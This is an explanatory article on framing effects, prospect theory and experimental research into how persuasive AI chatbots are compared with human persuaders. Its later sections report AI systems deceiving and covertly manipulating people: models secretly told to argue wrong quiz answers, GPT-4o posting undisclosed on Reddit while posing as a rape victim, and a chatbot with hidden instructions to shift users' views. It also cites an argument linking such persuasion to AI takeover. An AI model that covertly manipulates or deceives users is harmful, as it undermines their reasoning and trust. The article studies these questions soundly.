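# Manipulation of people through AI-generated persuasion and framing

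## What framing, loss messages and manipulation are

Framing is the choice of how to describe something, including which words to use, which facts to put first and which to leave out. A framing effect is a change in a person's choice or opinion caused by how something is described. Advertisers, political campaigns and health agencies all use framing, often with emotional appeals and warnings about loss. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write such messages in large numbers and can argue a case in conversation with one person at a time. Researchers disagree about how much danger this adds, partly over the evidence and partly because "framing" and "loss" each cover several things that work differently.

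### The disease problem

The best-known framing experiment appears in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981). In short classroom questionnaires, they asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease likely to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 students read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the sure programme. Another 155 students read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths: 400 people would die under the first, while the second carried a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the sure programme.

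On average, 200 people survive under either programme, in either wording. A general preference for safety cannot explain the result, because a cautious person should choose the sure programme both times. The reversal also conflicts with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. In that theory, a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total, so describing the same outcomes in terms of survivors or deaths should not change the choice. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

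Framing can lead people to make a clear mistake, even if neither answer to the disease problem is one. In another question from the same paper, respondents made two choices presented together, and 73% took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000, and also took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, these choices gave them a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the two combined bets to 86 other people, all of them picked the better one.

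Framing can also work without mentioning losses. When one group was offered a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, 42% chose the $30. A second group read about a two-stage game with the same overall chances. The game had a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with no prize. Players who reached the second stage would get either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45, but they had to choose between these before the game began. This time, 74% chose the $30. Tversky and Kahneman called this a pseudocertainty effect, because the $30 seemed certain even though the player might never reach the second stage. One participant in ten played these games for real money.

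### Prospect theory and the worked calculation

Tversky and Kahneman explained these results with prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risky options. It differs from expected utility theory in two ways. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point instead of judging their final position, and they give each outcome a decision weight instead of using its stated probability.

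A value function describes the first change. It flattens as amounts grow, in both directions, so that the step from $10 to $20 feels larger than the step from $110 to $120. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, a property called loss aversion. The form that Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted to their data is

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 · x^0.88 for a loss of x

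The exponent 0.88 sets the curvature (an exponent of 1 would give a straight line) and the multiplier 2.25 sets the loss aversion. The weighting function converts a stated probability p into a decision weight:

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

with c = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. It gives small probabilities too much weight and middling and large ones too little. A change in probability counts for most near the ends of the scale, so that going from a 90% chance of a prize to certainty matters more to people than going from 30% to 40%.

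These figures are medians from 25 graduate students, who attended three one-hour sessions and repeatedly chose between a gamble and a series of sure amounts of money. Applying them to lives is therefore an illustration, but it shows which parts of the theory produce the result.

In the first wording the reference point is that nobody survives, so every life saved is a gain. In the second it is that nobody dies, so every death is a loss. The worth of each option is the value of its outcome times the decision weight:

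| Option | Value of the outcome | Decision weight | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 saved for certain | 105.9 | 1 | 105.9 |
| One-third chance that 600 are saved | 278.5 | 0.336 | 93.6 |
| 400 die for certain | −438.5 | 1 | −438.5 |
| Two-thirds chance that 600 die | −626.5 | 0.564 | −353.1 |

The sure programme scores higher than the gamble when the outcomes are described as lives saved, by about 106 to 94, but the gamble scores higher when they are described as deaths, at −353 against −438 for the sure programme. The students' preferences reversed in the same way.

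Curvature produces the first half of the reversal. Saving 600 people is worth less than three times as much as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth less than saving 200 for certain. The weighting function has almost no effect here, since it turns a probability of 0.333 into a weight of 0.336. In the second half, curvature and weighting both favour the gamble, and weighting has the larger effect. With the plain probability of two-thirds, the gamble would come to about −418, only slightly better than the sure option's −438.

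Loss aversion plays no role here. Both options in the second wording are losses, so the multiplier of 2.25 applies equally to each. Without it, the sure loss is worth −195 and the gamble −157, so the gamble is still better by the same proportion. The textbook chapter *The reflection effect* explains the disease problem with a value function that has no loss-aversion term and uses a square root for both gains and losses. With unweighted probabilities, that function values the sure gain at 14.1 and the gamble at 8.2 in the first wording, and the sure loss at −20 and the gamble at −16.3 in the second.

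Later estimates show the same pattern with different numbers. In *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. Their averages correspond to exponents of about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses. These curves bend more than the 1992 curve, enough to produce the reversal without probability weighting. Estimates varied widely between studies, and the method of questioning predicted the results better than any other feature the team recorded. The formula describes average choices fairly well but is a poor guide to what a given group of people will do.

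### Why the disease problem says little about loss-framed appeals

A loss-framed message describes what a person will lose by not acting, while a gain-framed message describes what they will gain by acting. Writers on persuasion often trace the supposed power of loss-framed messages to prospect theory, usually citing the disease problem. That problem does not support their claim. Describing the outcomes as deaths led more students to choose a gamble over a sure option, but nobody measured whether it made them more eager to save lives or quicker to act, and neither wording recommended a programme.

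Health researchers have a more careful version of this argument, which *Effect of persuasive messages on National Health Service Organ Donor Registrations*, a trial covering one million UK road taxpayers, sets out in its introduction. People take risks to avoid losses, so loss-framed messages should suit behaviour that feels risky, such as breast screening, which may bring bad news. Gain-framed messages should suit safe, preventive behaviour such as using sunscreen.

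"Risk" means different things in the two statements. In prospect theory, a risky option is one whose outcome could turn out better or worse than the sure alternative. In the health version, it is one that might lead to something unpleasant. Screening fits this second meaning, but people often go for screening to reduce their uncertainty, so it is a strange counterpart to the gamble. The disease problem also gave people two fully specified options and a fixed reference point for both, while a screening leaflet describes only one course of action and doesn't fix a reference point.

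A better argument for loss-framed messages starts from loss aversion, which has good evidence behind it. Researchers usually measure it with gambles that mix a gain and a loss. In the 1992 experiment, people facing an even chance of losing $100 wanted a possible win of about $202 before they would accept. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean multiplier of 1.955 (95% interval 1.820 to 2.102), which suggests that losses weigh about twice as much as gains.

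Suppose one leaflet tells a household that insulating the loft will save it $200 a year, and another that leaving the loft bare will cost it $200 a year. If readers of the second leaflet treat the $200 as a loss, they should give it about twice the weight they would give a gain of the same size. But a household that thinks of its present bills as normal may read both leaflets as offering a gain. Prospect theory predicts a person's choice once the reference point is set, but it has no rule for predicting which reference point a message will produce, and Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1992 that "no formal theory of framing is available". So the size of loss aversion in gambling experiments does not settle how well loss-framed messages work, which only trials of the messages can show.

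### Kinds of framing

The leaflets and the disease problem are different kinds of framing. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth argued in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (1998) that the framing literature looked contradictory because researchers had treated three kinds of framing as one.

Risky-choice framing changes people's willingness to take a risk, and the disease problem is the standard example. Attribute framing describes one property of something favourably or unfavourably, which changes how people rate it. In *The Psychology of Framing*, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) give the example of ground beef, which people rate as less greasy and better tasting when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat". The label still affects the ratings of people who read it and then taste the beef. No gamble is involved, and the usual explanation is that a favourable word brings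 favourable associations to mind. Goal framing, as in the loft leaflets, describes the consequences of acting or of failing to act, which changes how persuasive an appeal is. The three kinds probably work through different mechanisms, so a large effect of one is weak evidence for an effect of another.

Researchers also separate frames by whether the facts stay the same. In equivalence framing, two wordings state the same facts, as "200 of 600 saved" and "400 of 600 die" do. In emphasis framing, a speaker stresses some true considerations over others, so both the content and the wording differ. *A Theory of Framing and Opinion Formation in Competitive Elite Environments* (Chong and Druckman, 2007) uses the example of a Ku Klux Klan rally, which politicians can present as a question of free speech or of public safety. Both considerations are relevant, and citizens who hear only about free speech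 receive different information from those who hear only about public safety.

A single experiment can contain both equivalence and emphasis framing. In *The Effect of Gain-versus-Loss Framing*, Hameleers and Boukes showed Dutch citizens scenarios about the COVID-19 pandemic. The scenarios described either gains or losses (equivalence framing) and dealt with either victims of the virus or economic damage (emphasis framing).

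Most political and commercial persuasion uses emphasis framing. This makes its effects harder to interpret, because a person who changes their mind after reading an argument about public safety may have learned something.

Flusberg and colleagues argue that framing effects are mostly a sensible response to messages that carry different information. Even in equivalence framing, they argue, wordings with the same literal content can differ in what they imply. One of their examples is a press report on a real study in which boys and girls had performed equally well at maths. Some participants read that girls do just as well as boys, others that boys do just as well as girls. Both groups of participants tended to conclude that the children named second had more natural talent. This inference was wrong but understandable, because speakers normally compare a newcomer with an established standard,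 and the sentence presented the children named second as the standard. The effect vanished when participants read that girls and boys do equally well.

This account fits the maths report and probably the beef example, but it fits the pair of bets badly, because no guess about what the questioner meant can justify giving up $10.

### Emotional appeals, persuasion and manipulation

An emotional appeal is a message, or part of one, that tries to change a person's mind by arousing a feeling such as fear, guilt, anger or hope. Aristotle called it pathos and listed it alongside appeals to reason (logos) and to the speaker's standing (ethos). Emotional appeals overlap with loss framing, but a loss-framed message can leave most people calm, as a notice that a discount ends on Friday does, and a gain-framed message can be an emotional appeal, such as a charity's picture of a child restored to health.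 An experiment that compares a frightening message about losses with a dry one about gains therefore changes both the framing and the emotional content.

In this research, persuasion commonly means any communication intended to change beliefs or behaviour, whether by fair or unfair means. Framing is not always persuasion, because people also frame things without meaning to. Someone who writes "girls do just as well as boys" may only want to report a finding.

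Manipulation is a narrower category, and can be defined as persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning. A false deadline fits this definition because it is meant to stop the buyer from comparing prices, whereas a true deadline is a fact the buyer needs. A message that causes fear is not necessarily manipulative. An accurate warning about a gas leak should frighten people, and the fear helps them respond to a real reason to act. Lies are harder to classify because a lie can supply a false premise while leaving a person's reasoning intact, and philosophers disagree about where to draw the boundary.

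The definition refers to how a message influences a person, which an observer can rarely see. To count manipulation, researchers often look instead for manipulative cues, which are recognisable tactics such as an appeal to guilt or false urgency. A cue is evidence of an attempt to manipulate, but it doesn't show that the attempt worked, because the reader may not notice the cue or may take offence at it.

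### How researchers measure the effect of a message

To measure persuasion, researchers randomly assign people to receive a message, a different message or none, and then compare the groups. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups alike in age, politics and everything else, so a later difference between them is the effect of the message.

In a survey experiment, researchers recruit people, usually for pay, have them read a message or hold a conversation, and then ask them questions. Almost everyone pays attention, and the answers come within minutes. The disease problem is an early, simple example. A field experiment studies people in or close to their ordinary activities, and often records what they do as well as what they say. The organ donor trial, which counted registrations, is one example. Many people in a field experiment never read the message, and those who do have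 other things on their minds, so the same words should have smaller effects.

Researchers usually report effects in percentage points. If 72% of one group and 22% of another choose the sure programme, the effect of the wording is 50 points. To measure opinions, they often ask people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 and compare the averages. Percentage points differ from per cent. A message that raises the share of people who donate from 2% to 3% has an effect of one point, but it increases the number of donors by 50%. A headline can use either figure, and the 50% increase sounds much larger.

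Researchers usually compare studies that use different scales by converting their results to standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out people's answers are. If answers on a 0–100 scale follow a bell curve with an SD of 25, about two-thirds of people fall within 25 points of the average. A message that shifts the average on that scale by 5 points has an effect of 0.2 SD. The 50-percentage-point gap in the disease problem is about 1 SD, which is very large for persuasion research.

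Detecting small effects requires large studies. With roughly 150 people in each group, the disease problem has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, which hardly matters when the gap is 50. On the scale described above, narrowing the margin to one point would take about 4,800 people in each group. A small experiment that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. Yet even a one-point effect can involve a great many people in an election or a national campaign.

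Some researchers expect AI to make mass manipulation effective, because it can produce persuasive messages and conversations at a scale that human persuaders never reached. Others expect the effects to stay small outside experiments, because in everyday life people pay little attention, hear opposing messages and already hold opinions. Still others hold that manipulation wrongs the people it targets even when it fails to change their minds.

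## The view that AI will make mass manipulation effective

People who expect AI to make mass manipulation effective argue that skilled persuasion will no longer be scarce. A good canvasser or debater takes years to train and can talk to only a few people an hour. Leaflets and advertisements reach millions, but they cannot be adapted to each reader's objections. Proponents say that AI systems now persuade better than expert humans, and that whoever has the best system can run it in millions of conversations at once.

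One person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 117 years to hold a million conversations of 14 minutes each, the median length in the main experiments on this question. An early essay, *Risks from AI persuasion*, treats this time as the real constraint. It argues that a short exchange with a stranger rarely changes what people do about important matters, while friends and partners probably have much more influence. If people spend enough time with AI, it could therefore have a very large effect without superhuman skill. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) likewise warns that increasingly human-like systems may form ongoing relationships with users and become more persuasive as a result.

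### Who holds this view, and how far they go

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this could "lead to some very strange outcomes" (Lee 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). He did not explain why he expected this or say when it might happen.

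Two years later, Altman described a different worry to the economist Tyler Cowen on the podcast Conversations with Tyler (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). He said that if the whole world talks to one model, the model might subtly convince people of something without anyone intending it. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade.

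*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, gives the fullest version of the case. Linch argues that AI persuasion is already well within the human range and is reasonably likely to pass the best humans in the near future. By "superhuman", Linch means something like a system substantially better at politics than Bill Clinton, not one capable of hypnosis. Linch argues that manipulation at this level would be a key capability in many of the most likely early routes to an AI takeover. Even without a takeover, it could be catastrophic by spreading false beliefs or entrenching preferences that people would have dropped on reflection.

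Linch is more cautious about the present. The essay ranks mid-2026 systems as persuaders between professionals and the best humans in laboratory conversations. Outside the laboratory, where Linch sees little sign of their influence, it ranks them only between the median person and the median professional. A note in the essay adds that superhuman persuasion now looks somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research, and that pausing AI may be the greater priority.

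Part of the argument rests on honest persuasion rather than manipulation. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that really is in their interests and show them the evidence. An AI system could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both its operator and the person it is talking to. Binder treats honest persuasion as a lower bound on what AI could do, and any skill at manipulation would add to it.

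Most of the experimental evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and two other universities. They claim less than Linch does. They conclude that the best AI systems out-persuade expert humans in text conversation, and they consider the consequences for society hard to predict.

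### The contest with expert humans

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments in which 6,923 paid online participants held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, which dealt with opinions, each participant rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, then chatted by text with a randomly assigned partner. The partner was a human persuader, an AI persuader or, for the control group, an AI that discussed something non-political. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a human or a machine. After a median of six exchanges, they rated their agreement again.

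The AI persuaders were six models from four companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and were instructed to persuade by supplying information. The human persuaders came from five classes, and the team took care to give them a fair chance. Random laypeople were ordinary crowd workers. Selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 crowd workers who had competed in a four-round persuasion tournament. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. They also voted on which policy positions everyone would argue. Professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The fifth class was debaters who returned for coaching.

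Everyone except the random laypeople competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000. The selected laypeople and the debaters also earned a bonus averaging between £8 and £10 per conversation, based on how their effect compared with AI's.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay and preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12; none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
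| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24; 3 hours of tournament practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30; 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | £30; 16 hours of paid preparation, 7 of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved opinion by about 13 points on average, more than any class of human, and it was the most persuasive on all ten policy positions. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the class. The most persuasive individual human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below AI's average in the first two experiments.

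For the coaching, 43 debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with it, read its instructions and see how far each of their own past conversations had shifted the other person's opinion. They could also stop at any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote messages 19% longer and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their effect rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance. Measured against AI's results in the same experiment, the gap narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table for uncoached debaters is smaller than 6.0 because it uses AI's average across all three experiments.)

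The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. In another test in the same experiment, the team made some of the AI persuaders wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep to roughly the debaters' length. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

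When the team slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, it was no more persuasive than a well-prepared debater. Its advantage had come from writing far more in the same time, and the slowed version made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Because the team changed speed and length together, the test cannot show which mattered more. The tie does little to ease fears of mass manipulation, since no campaign would slow its own system down. But it suggests that the AI's lead depends on people being willing to read long messages, and that the lead might shrink in speech, where everyone talks at much the same pace.

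The experiments had other limits, so the result does not show that AI is more persuasive than all human persuaders. Participants were matched with strangers, whereas a friend or a family doctor starts with trust. The team did not test salespeople, negotiators or politicians. It also disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, which may have slowed persuaders who would normally use prepared answers.

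Experiments may also understate what AI can do. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) compares two tests of GPT-4o against users of a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. When OpenAI had contractors rate the model's written arguments, it ranked at about the 78th percentile. When researchers in Zurich secretly let it post on the forum, it reached the 98th percentile for changing minds. One account posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Rated quality and changed minds are different measures, so the two percentiles are not directly comparable. But Linch rightly notes that a real manipulator could also lie, which most experimenters do not allow.

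### Donations to charity

People can report a change of opinion without giving anything up, so Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations in their fourth experiment. Participants talked by text either to one of 18 canvassers from the firm AppcoUK or to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, which the researchers chose because AppcoUK had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023.

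The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, out of a £1 bonus. AI raised them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much (a difference of 14.7 pence, 95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). With AI, the share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated more.

Participants also rated their partner on seven ways of encouraging a donation, and AI scored higher than the canvassers on all of them. The widest gaps were on implementation intentions, which are concrete plans for acting (15.0 points), and commitment escalation, which is moving from a small commitment to a larger one (12.6 points). Two of the seven, emotional activation (stirring the participant's feelings) and anticipated regret (the thought of later being sorry not to have given), are close to the emotional and loss-framed appeals described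 earlier.

The AI was instructed to talk about the results of giving, and participants rated their partner, not its messages. The ratings therefore do not show that the AI won by appealing to feelings. Someone who has just given away 60 pence may well rate the partner higher on everything, a possibility that Hackenburg and colleagues raise.

Linch thinks the donation result is weaker than it looks, because decisions about fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to ordinary giving. The money was also a bonus that participants had only just received, and the canvassers, who normally work in person, had to persuade by text. Still, participants were making a real choice about real money, and AI's lead was proportionally larger here than in any of the contests over opinion.

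### Earlier comparisons

AI's clear lead over human persuaders is recent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared language models with human persuaders. The two were about equally persuasive, with an average difference of 0.02 SD in AI's favour (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09).

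That average is now out of date, since the search for studies ended in May 2025 and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In seven of the twelve comparisons, people read a single message and could not reply. Results also varied considerably between studies. When Hölbling and colleagues controlled for the model and the topic, AI did relatively better in conversations than in single messages, by about half a standard deviation. They warn against relying on this figure because they fitted several factors to only twelve data points, but it agrees with the later evidence that AI gains most from a live exchange.

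Older systems also wrote more than human persuaders did. In UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), a University of British Columbia researcher describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. GPT-4 also offered practical help, such as naming vegan brands to buy. The human persuaders were better at asking questions.

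### Deception, and the reluctance to argue back

Changing someone's mind about a policy with accurate facts is not manipulation, and policy questions seldom have a right answer to check the result against, whereas quiz questions do. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people answer ten two-choice questions for money. Most chatted with a human or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, while answering. On each question the persuader had secret instructions to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one, and human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

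People answering alone got 70.2% of the questions right. When a human argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 62.4%, and when Claude did, it fell to 55.1%, about twice the drop. When the persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 78.0% with a human and 82.4% with Claude. The share of people who followed the persuader was 3.5 points higher for Claude than for humans when the persuader was truthful, and 10.3 points higher when it was deceptive. The truthful gap was smaller partly because 85% of people already followed the truthful humans, which left Claude little room to do better.

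Claude's advantage over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by roughly a point with each question, mostly on questions where it was arguing for the wrong answer. People who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed it less often afterward (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). Human persuaders did not lose influence in the same way. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not differ significantly from humans overall, though it too was better than they were at misleading people.

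People can learn to distrust an AI that misleads them if they catch it, as they sometimes can in a quiz when they know the answer. The participants in the policy conversations mostly had no such check. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a partner's claims that were false and the participant's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. This is probably the best evidence for calling such persuasion "manipulation", because it suggests that an operator who did not care about accuracy would face few consequences within a single conversation.

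*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people resisted persuasion less when they believed they were talking to an AI. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise, with a partner who took the other side. Some believed that the partner was a person and others that it was an AI. A language model wrote the replies in both cases, so any difference came from the belief. Those who thought they were talking to an AI used fewer words like "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own view, and changed their minds more.

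Tomaino suggests that people argue less with AI because they enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying it on a machine, whose position they take to be fixed. Arguing makes people think of new reasons for what they already believe, so those who don't argue are easier to persuade. The remaining results fit this explanation. AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or when they gave participants the goal of persuading it. It disappeared when participants received a message they couldn't reply to.

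Exercise times are a low-stakes subject, and people may argue harder about abortion or their own savings, whoever they think they are talking to. The effect is also separate from AI's lead over the debaters and canvassers, since Hackenburg and colleagues had not told participants whether their partner was an AI. If the effect holds for subjects people care about, a persuader that is openly an AI could do somewhat better than those experiments suggest, and labeling it as AI would not put people on their guard.

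### What the case assumes

These experiments support the prediction of mass manipulation only if people would also engage with AI persuasion outside a study. Participants were paid to have a conversation about policy, but a campaign cannot count on 14 minutes of a stranger's attention. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI is superhuman at persuasion in studies, but argues that this has not carried over to the real world because AI can win a debate but cannot make people listen.

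The effects also have to last until people vote, buy or give. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants months later, AI had still changed opinions more than the human persuaders had, but most of its effect was gone, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. A campaign might make up for this by using AI to talk to people repeatedly, but nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether people tire of them, as the quiz takers seem to have done.

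Finally, for mass manipulation to be effective, rivals must not cancel each other out, as they may if every party and company has an equally good system. Hackenburg and colleagues see two ways in which power could still shift. Rich campaigns, corporations and states may get better systems than their opponents, or use them more widely. Where access is equal, the companies that build the models could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The researchers also note that cheap persuasion could instead help small charities and grassroots activists against better-funded rivals.

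Altman's later worry depends on fewer of these assumptions. Hundreds of millions of people already choose to talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, so a model that leaned one way would already have an audience. It would also face no organised opponent, since nobody would be running a campaign. The worry does assume that most people use the same model, or that the leading models lean in the same direction.

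## The view that effects outside experiments will stay small

People who expect small effects generally accept the experimental results but doubt that they will hold when people aren't paid to take part. Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuasiveness is the easy part, getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view the person already has is harder still. Tadepalli makes a similar argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by the political scientists Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), reports a large field experiment that tested the idea.

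### The argument from scarce attention

A message can persuade people only if they receive it and then accept it. Survey experiments pay people to receive it, but a canvasser has to keep someone from closing the door, and a social media post competes with everything else on the screen. The effect on a whole population is roughly the effect on the people who engage multiplied by the share who engage, so even a very persuasive system can have little effect if that share is tiny.

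Tadepalli adds that participants trust the AI by default, and that their willingness to take part suggests they don't hold their beliefs very strongly. The second point is weak, since people join such studies mainly for the pay, and probably often before they know which policy they will discuss. Velez and colleagues give a better reason to expect resistance. People who bring up politics with a chatbot are likely to be the most politically engaged, and their attitudes tend to be the hardest to change. People with weak opinions and little interest in politics would be easier to persuade, but they are the least likely to start such a conversation or stay in it.

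Simon cites an estimate that AI would cut the cost of winning over a voter by only about a quarter to a half, because a campaign would still have to pay to reach people.

### What campaigns achieved before AI

Conventional campaigns have a poor record of changing votes. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments, in which campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters and left others alone, and added nine of their own. The average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was about zero. They found two exceptions. Campaigns had an effect when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to identify persuadable voters. They also had an effect when they contacted voters long before election day and the effect was measured immediately, but it later faded.

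Advertisements have slightly larger effects, at least when people watch them. For *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck showed 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign to 34,000 people in 59 survey experiments. The advertisements moved ratings of the candidates by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect was similarly small for Democrats and Republicans, for attacks and positive messages, and early and late in the campaign.

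These viewers took part in a survey, so inattention cannot be the main reason the advertisements had so little effect. More likely, people already knew a lot about the candidates. An AI system would face the same obstacle in a presidential race, though conversations may overcome more of it than advertisements do. Tadepalli describes experiments around recent elections in the United States, Canada and Poland in which talking to an AI had effects several times larger than those of typical political advertisements, though these experiments also used recruited participants.

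### The stealth experiment

Velez and colleagues tested what an AI persuader could do when users choose the topic. They built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and other standard features of commercial assistants, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. In the summer of 2026 they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Although they paid participants, only 4,423 people enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand of those emailed.

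For four weeks, participants used the platform for paid tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, to get used to it. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The team then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for eight weeks. The stealth group of 1,422 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The chatbot was supposed to argue briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally. A control group of 1,106 used an unmodified chatbot. The other 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation, inside a survey, with a chatbot that argued openly against their view. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they held at least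 ten conversations.

The researchers chose UBI to give covert persuasion a good chance. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, politicians of both parties have backed similar ideas, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs and money. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the stealth group had seen the chatbot mention it. For all three groups, the team then added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen a mention. The researchers estimate that reaching that figure without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks. The chatbot raised UBI in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations.

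| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes to UBI (SD) | 0.034 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Median words about UBI in a conversation that raised it | 54 | 212 |

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes roughly a tenth as much as one open conversation did. The last outcome, support for monthly payments of $1,500, treats the question as a yes-or-no vote. On that measure the covert effect was indistinguishable from zero, but the interval also includes a shift of nearly 4 points. The SD figure is more precise because it combines three questions and uses the full range of answers.

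Rare exposure explains only part of the gap. For people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 SD, still about a fifth of the overt effect. They also used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings to bring up UBI would arise. The third with the most predicted openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their attitudes moved no further. A sentence or two about UBI in a conversation about something else is probably a weak message, even when repeated often.

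Timing accounts for some of the remaining difference. The overt group answered questions straight after the conversation, while many people in the covert group had last seen an argument about UBI days or weeks earlier. Among the 24% of respondents whose conversations had offered an opening to bring up UBI within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, though this is only suggestive because they were not a random subset. The team had planned another survey four weeks later, which would have shown how much of the overt effect lasted, but dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

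Secrecy does not seem to be what kept the covert effect on UBI small. In a side test during the third week of the habituation period, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to present the benefits of social media for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.168 SD in favour of social media, about five times the covert effect on UBI. Three weeks later the difference was still 0.10 SD. The test was not registered in advance, and it compares the one-sided version with the balanced one, not with having no conversation. But it suggests that a hidden bias can shift attitudes fairly well on a subject the user is already discussing.

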